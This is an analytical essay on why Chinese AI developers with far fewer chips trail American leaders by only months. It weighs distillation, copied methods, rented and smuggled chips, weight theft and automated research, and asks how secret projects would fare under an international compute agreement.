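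One scenario assumes that a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, when the world has about 200 million. Roughly half of the world's chips are doing AI research, so the secret project has about a two-hundredth as much research compute as everyone else combined. In a separate estimate, a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the agreement could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that the United States would detect them.

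The authors expect the secret project to progress slowly because compute is a main driver of progress and the project has so little of it. Under an extension of the AI Futures Model's power law, a developer with a two-hundredth of the chips would be about 60 times slower, so it would need five years to make a month of the larger developer's progress. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the tenfold cut in compute used in the simulations. It also compares the secret project with a single developer that uses all the world's research chips at full speed, which the agreement forbids.

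The secret project's 500,000 H100-equivalents is a lot in absolute terms, since SpaceXAI had about 620,000 at the end of 2025. If 50,000 chips can run about 1.1 million automated researchers, 5% of the project's chips could run more than half a million. The project would have plenty of researchers if it had a model that could do the work. Its progress would be slow only if those researchers couldn't run enough experiments, or if the project started with poor algorithms.

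Algorithms are harder to contain than chips, because people can carry an idea out of a laboratory. Plan A assumes that some algorithms will leak, so it restricts algorithmic progress heavily and lets legal developers improve their models mostly by using more compute. A secret project could copy a better training method, but it would not have enough chips to repeat a training run that needs millions of them.

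Davidson objects that this leaves the world with a large stock of chips that could quickly speed up research if the agreement collapsed. Research speed depends on chips, which holds back a cheater but would make a collapse more dangerous. Limiting compute instead would avoid that danger and be easier to enforce, as one of the group's members acknowledges. But a secret project's chips would then be a larger share of the total.

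### A lead without a multiplier

Anthropic also describes two possible futures in its paper about 2028, but gives no research speeds. In the first, the United States closes the gaps in its chip controls and stops Chinese developers from distilling American models. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and the lead is growing. In the second, the gaps stay open or widen, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

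Anthropic writes that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", but doesn't calculate how many months of lead extra chips would provide. It cites one study's estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

A gap in ch(chip) stocks could produce a lead of that size even if the advantage didn't compound. Suppose capability depended only on chips, and both countries' stocks grew fourfold a year. A country with one-eleventh of the other's chips would need 21 months to reach the other's present stock. If stocks only doubled each year, it would need about three and a half years. A lead of 12 to 24 months would therefore be plausible even if AI did no research, so it isn't evidence that automation makes the advantage grow.

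The two futures differ mainly in how many chips China gets and how much it can copy, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies that would lead to the first. The AI Futures Project has no model to sell, and its forecast for loosely enforced controls is similar to Anthropic's second future. It expected China to lag by three to six months, even though it assumed the United States had five times China's compute.

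## Why are developers with far fewer chips only months behind?

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI spent even more. Yet the best Chinese open model is only about three months behind the best American model that the public can use. If chips determine the pace of research, developers with so few of them should be much further behind.

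Whole countries show a similar pattern. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has about seven times China's computing capacity and a lead of six to nine months. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to compare single sites. Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

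American developers don't rank in order of how many chips they have either. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had more chips than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the main indexes a year later. Amazon, which owns far more AI chips than most developers, released an open model in December 2026 that was almost six months behind. But Amazon rents many of its chips to other companies, so its own researchers may have far fewer.

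### How many months?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the first day on which a public closed model scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model.

The size of the gap depends on the test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) measured Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, in several ways. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) covered only cybersecurity.

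| Test | Best Chinese model | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 | scaling01 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | Raschka |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 | scaling01 |
| Cybersecurity tests, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 | Barry |
| FrontierMath, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | more than 7 | scaling01 |

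Chinese models do best on tests of everyday coding and agent work, which are well known and easy to train for. Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points when it came out in October, compared with 58 for the best model (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It then revised its index, adding scientific research tasks, harder reasoning and more questions that it keeps private. On the new version, Kimi scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 (TMTPost, *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, "Why are American models ahead again?"). Some of the wider gap comes from newer American models, not the new tests.

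These models are still useful outside tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic built its revenue on.

All the figures in the table measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. The follower can take longer than that to reach the leader's present ability, as scaling01 points out. Kimi K3 scored about 155.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Moonshot's models have been gaining about 14 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, according to Bogaart and colleagues. At its usual rate, Moonshot would reach that score around November 2027, a year after Anthropic did.

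Such projections can be too pessimistic about followers. In the summer, scaling01 expected Moonshot to match Anthropic's April model, Mythos Preview, in late December. By early November, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index. scaling01 rates Fable 5 about as highly as Mythos Preview, but its index differs from the Progress Index, so this does not prove the projection wrong.

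Comparing public models also understates the American lead. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before Anthropic announced it. Chinese developers also test their models before release, but American developers may test for longer, and scaling01 guesses that this difference adds about a month to the gap.

### What the chips alone would predict

If both developers' chip stocks grow fourfold a year and neither learns from the other, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips should be about 20 months behind. A three-month gap would normally mean the leader had only 1.4 times as many chips. To be that close with a tenth of the chips, the follower has to get about seven times as much out of each chip as the leader.

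The same calculation for other gaps gives the following advantages. The last column uses Parrack's estimate of the chip ratio between one leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart.

| Observed gap | Advantage needed per chip, with 10 times fewer chips | Advantage needed per chip, with 3.5 times fewer chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.1 times | 2.5 times |
| 6.5 months | 4.7 times | 1.7 times |
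| 9 months | 3.5 times | 1.2 times |

Either developers with fewer chips have an advantage of this size, or chips matter less than the calculation assumes. Epoch AI therefore examines whether each way of catching up helps developers with few chips much more than those with many.

Better ideas probably do not explain why developers with far fewer chips are only months behind. A shortage of chips does push developers to look for savings, and DeepSeek found several, including a way to shrink the cache that a model keeps of earlier text. A developer with smaller training runs also loses less when a risky design fails. But developers with more chips can test more ideas and pay more for talent. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. The transformer (the design behind today's language models), scaling laws and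 reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Epoch AI thinks that, if anything, new ideas favour developers with more chips.

### Learning from the leader's answers

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, does much better on Epoch AI's test. It helps a leader less than a follower, because the leader has no stronger rival model to learn from.

In one case of distillation, DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers from its own reasoning model, R1. On graduate-level science questions, the resulting models did as well as ordinary ones with several times the pretraining compute. On competition mathematics, they matched models with a hundred or more times the compute. The evidence is thinner across a broader range of tests. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one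 of the reasons. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

The experiments found several-fold savings in training a single model, which is about what a follower with a tenth of the chips would need to be three to nine months behind. The match is only rough, because the savings were measured only for training, and the follower also has fewer chips for its own experiments.

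A follower doesn't need many answers from a stronger model to train its own. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that teams linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It reported larger-scale activity in September. Qi Ruifeng, the Chinese AI entrepreneur who wrote the TMTPost essay, notes that the companies have not confirmed all the details, so how much their models gained is unknown. Qi thinks the most valuable material for training agents is the record of how a strong model finds a bug, tests a fix and tries again when the fix fails.

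The timing of Chinese progress is weaker evidence. Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025, according to scaling01. Distillation could explain this, but so could training aimed at the kinds of tasks in the index.

Distillation also has limits. R1 answered 71.5% of the science questions correctly. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights, distilled from R1, answered 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion answered 33.8%. Distilled models may do well on popular tests and worse on other work. To reason well on many kinds of task, a model also has to learn from its own trial and error, and the follower needs its own chips for that.

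### Copying methods

A follower can also learn how the leader built its models from publications, from researchers who change jobs, or by working backwards from the finished product. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing its first, o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computation used for o1, although its figure for o1 is a guess.

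A follower needs less computing power partly because the leader has shown what works. If the leader tried 20 designs and released a model based on the best one, a follower that can identify that design doesn't have to run the other 19 experiments. Merely knowing that something is possible can also persuade a developer to put more effort into it.

Copying does worse than distillation on Epoch AI's test because leaders also learn from followers. They read their rivals' papers and can study open models, and Qi believes that American companies have learned a good deal from DeepSeek about running models cheaply. Followers also still run their own experiments despite copying, and MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

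Copying also takes time. A developer that understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release might need another three months to train its own. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers only 52 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, which K3.1 Pro matched. Unless K3.1 Pro is just Kimi K3 with further training, Moonshot must have started work on it before it could study Fable 5.1. Copying Fable 5.1 therefore can't be the whole explanation, though Moonshot could have learned from earlier models.

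### Chips that the national totals miss

The gap in chips is smaller than China's 10% share of the world's AI compute suggests, because that figure leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. American rules barred the export of Nvidia's best chips to China, but in 2025 they still let foreign data centres rent those chips to Chinese customers, as TechSpot explains. Alibaba and ByteDance moved some of their training abroad to use them.

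Such rentals will give China the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. By comparison, Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025, though many Chinese companies share the rented chips. A failure of enforcement also let Huawei use a front company to obtain about 3 million chip dies made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). Together, these dies are equivalent to roughly another million H100s.

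China's own industry could not replace these sources soon. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Blablová and Rahman point out in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that the largest Chinese developers still rely mainly on Nvidia. The trouble these companies take to get foreign chips is evidence that compute matters to them, although they need chips for customers as well as for research.

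Leaders also use many of their chips for work other than research. If a leader with ten times the follower's chips uses half of them to serve customers, as OpenAI does, while the follower uses only a fifth, the leader has 6.3 times the follower's research compute. That would reduce the expected delay from 20 months to 16, so it explains only a small part of why followers are just months behind.

RAND argues that a country's total compute doesn't decide whether it can reach a given milestone, because a country with fewer chips can still concentrate enough of them to train one excellent model. In this view, the shortage limits how many companies can compete, how many approaches they can try and how widely they can offer their models.

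The argument is convincing for a single training run, since even American companies use only a small part of their compute for final runs. But RAND also predicted that China would probably match American models in 2025, and China had not done so by December 2026. And if AI does the research, building a model is no longer separate from running many AI workers, because a developer would need those workers to build the next model.

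### What automated research would change

Followers can distil only the models that leaders let them use. A leader could keep its best model for its own research and sell an older one. If customers get each model six months late, a follower that learns from the model's answers will usually stay at least about six months behind. If automation makes progress five times as fast, those six months contain as much progress as two and a half years used to. But by holding back its best model, the leader would lose some of the sales revenue that helps to buy its chips.

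Methods might leak less as well. An AI researcher doesn't move to a rival for a higher salary or talk about its work at a conference, and fewer people would need to know how the latest model works. But AI researchers would keep everything they know in files, so a single theft could reveal years of work. A follower would still need time to train a model with the methods it copied, and the leader would get further ahead in that time than it does today.

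Leaders could also move chips from serving customers to research. If the leader in the example raised the research share of its compute from half to 90%, its advantage in research compute would grow from 6.3 times to 11 times. Renting chips would become riskier for followers, because the owner of the data centre, or its government, could switch off much of their research workforce.

Stolen weights, by contrast, become more valuable with automation. So far, Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of using its models' answers, not of stealing their weights. A follower that stole a model able to do AI research would have a researcher as good as the leader's. With a tenth of the chips, it could run a tenth as many copies, and from then on it would progress at about a sixth of the leader's pace, according to the AI Futures Model.

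The effect of theft depends on how often the follower can steal. A year after a single theft, the follower would be ten months behind. If it stole the leader's latest model every three months, it would be at most two and a half months behind, and a little over one month on average. Regular theft would therefore hide most of the effect of having fewer chips on the quality of the follower's models, but not on how many copies it can run.

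So most of the help that followers get today would shrink if leaders automated their research and kept the results to themselves. Epoch AI similarly wrote in April 2026 that running more AI researchers could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in chips stayed the same. It thought the effect was no more than noticeable at the time. METR later found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that the effect is growing, though the finding does not show how much of the gain comes from chips.

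### Self-improving AI on a smaller budget

Chinese developers are also trying to automate AI research. Luo Fuli, who leads work on the phone maker Xiaomi's MiMo model, said in March 2026 that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the following year, and that a practical path to it had begun to appear. Chow (2026) reports in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that other leading Chinese companies and researchers are starting to discuss the idea.

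Others are less confident about keeping up. Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Qi argues that China's strategy of following quickly is now under pressure because chips are harder to get, American companies are blocking distillation, and American models are becoming cheaper to use. Qi's larger worry is that a leading model is also a tool for making the next product. If the leader no longer shares that tool, followers will need to build their own research loop.

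Qi expects limits on chips and energy to affect how fast such a loop runs and how far it gets, but not whether AI research becomes automated. A Chinese developer could therefore automate its research without matching the leader's pace. The danger for the follower is that the leader automates first and hides its results. The follower would then lose its source of help just when the leader starts to benefit most from its chips.

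### Weak compute or leaky results?

A gap of only months has two possible explanations. Compute may matter so little that good researchers can reach similar results on their own with far fewer chips, or it may matter a great deal but the leader's results reach followers soon after the leader produces them. If compute matters little, followers should match abilities the leader keeps secret about as quickly as public ones, but if they rely on the leader's results, the secret abilities should take them much longer to match.

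Some current evidence suggests that leaks help explain the short lag. Chinese models are further behind in cybersecurity, where leading developers restrict what their models will answer, and on an index with more private questions. But these tests are also harder, and followers may have put less work into doing well on them.

A better test may have begun in November 2026, when, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, the American government and AI companies moved to block smuggled chips, rented chips and the use of American models' answers all at once. In Parekh's illustration, the American lead grows to nine months, from three to six. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end.

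If the blocks hold and the gap stays near three months through 2027, both chips and leaks will look less important than most forecasters believe. This will take time to find out, because a gap measured by looking back in time can grow by at most one month per month. On Raschka's measure, it can't reach nine months before June 2027. Chinese developers may also be using lessons from before the blocks in the models they are already training.

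A wider gap would be harder to interpret, because the measures cut off both chips and answers from American models. Separating the two effects would require comparing developers that lost access to American models but kept different numbers of chips. If compute is important and leaks had been making up for having less of it, the developers with the most chips should fall behind least. If chips matter little, they should all fall behind by about the same amount.
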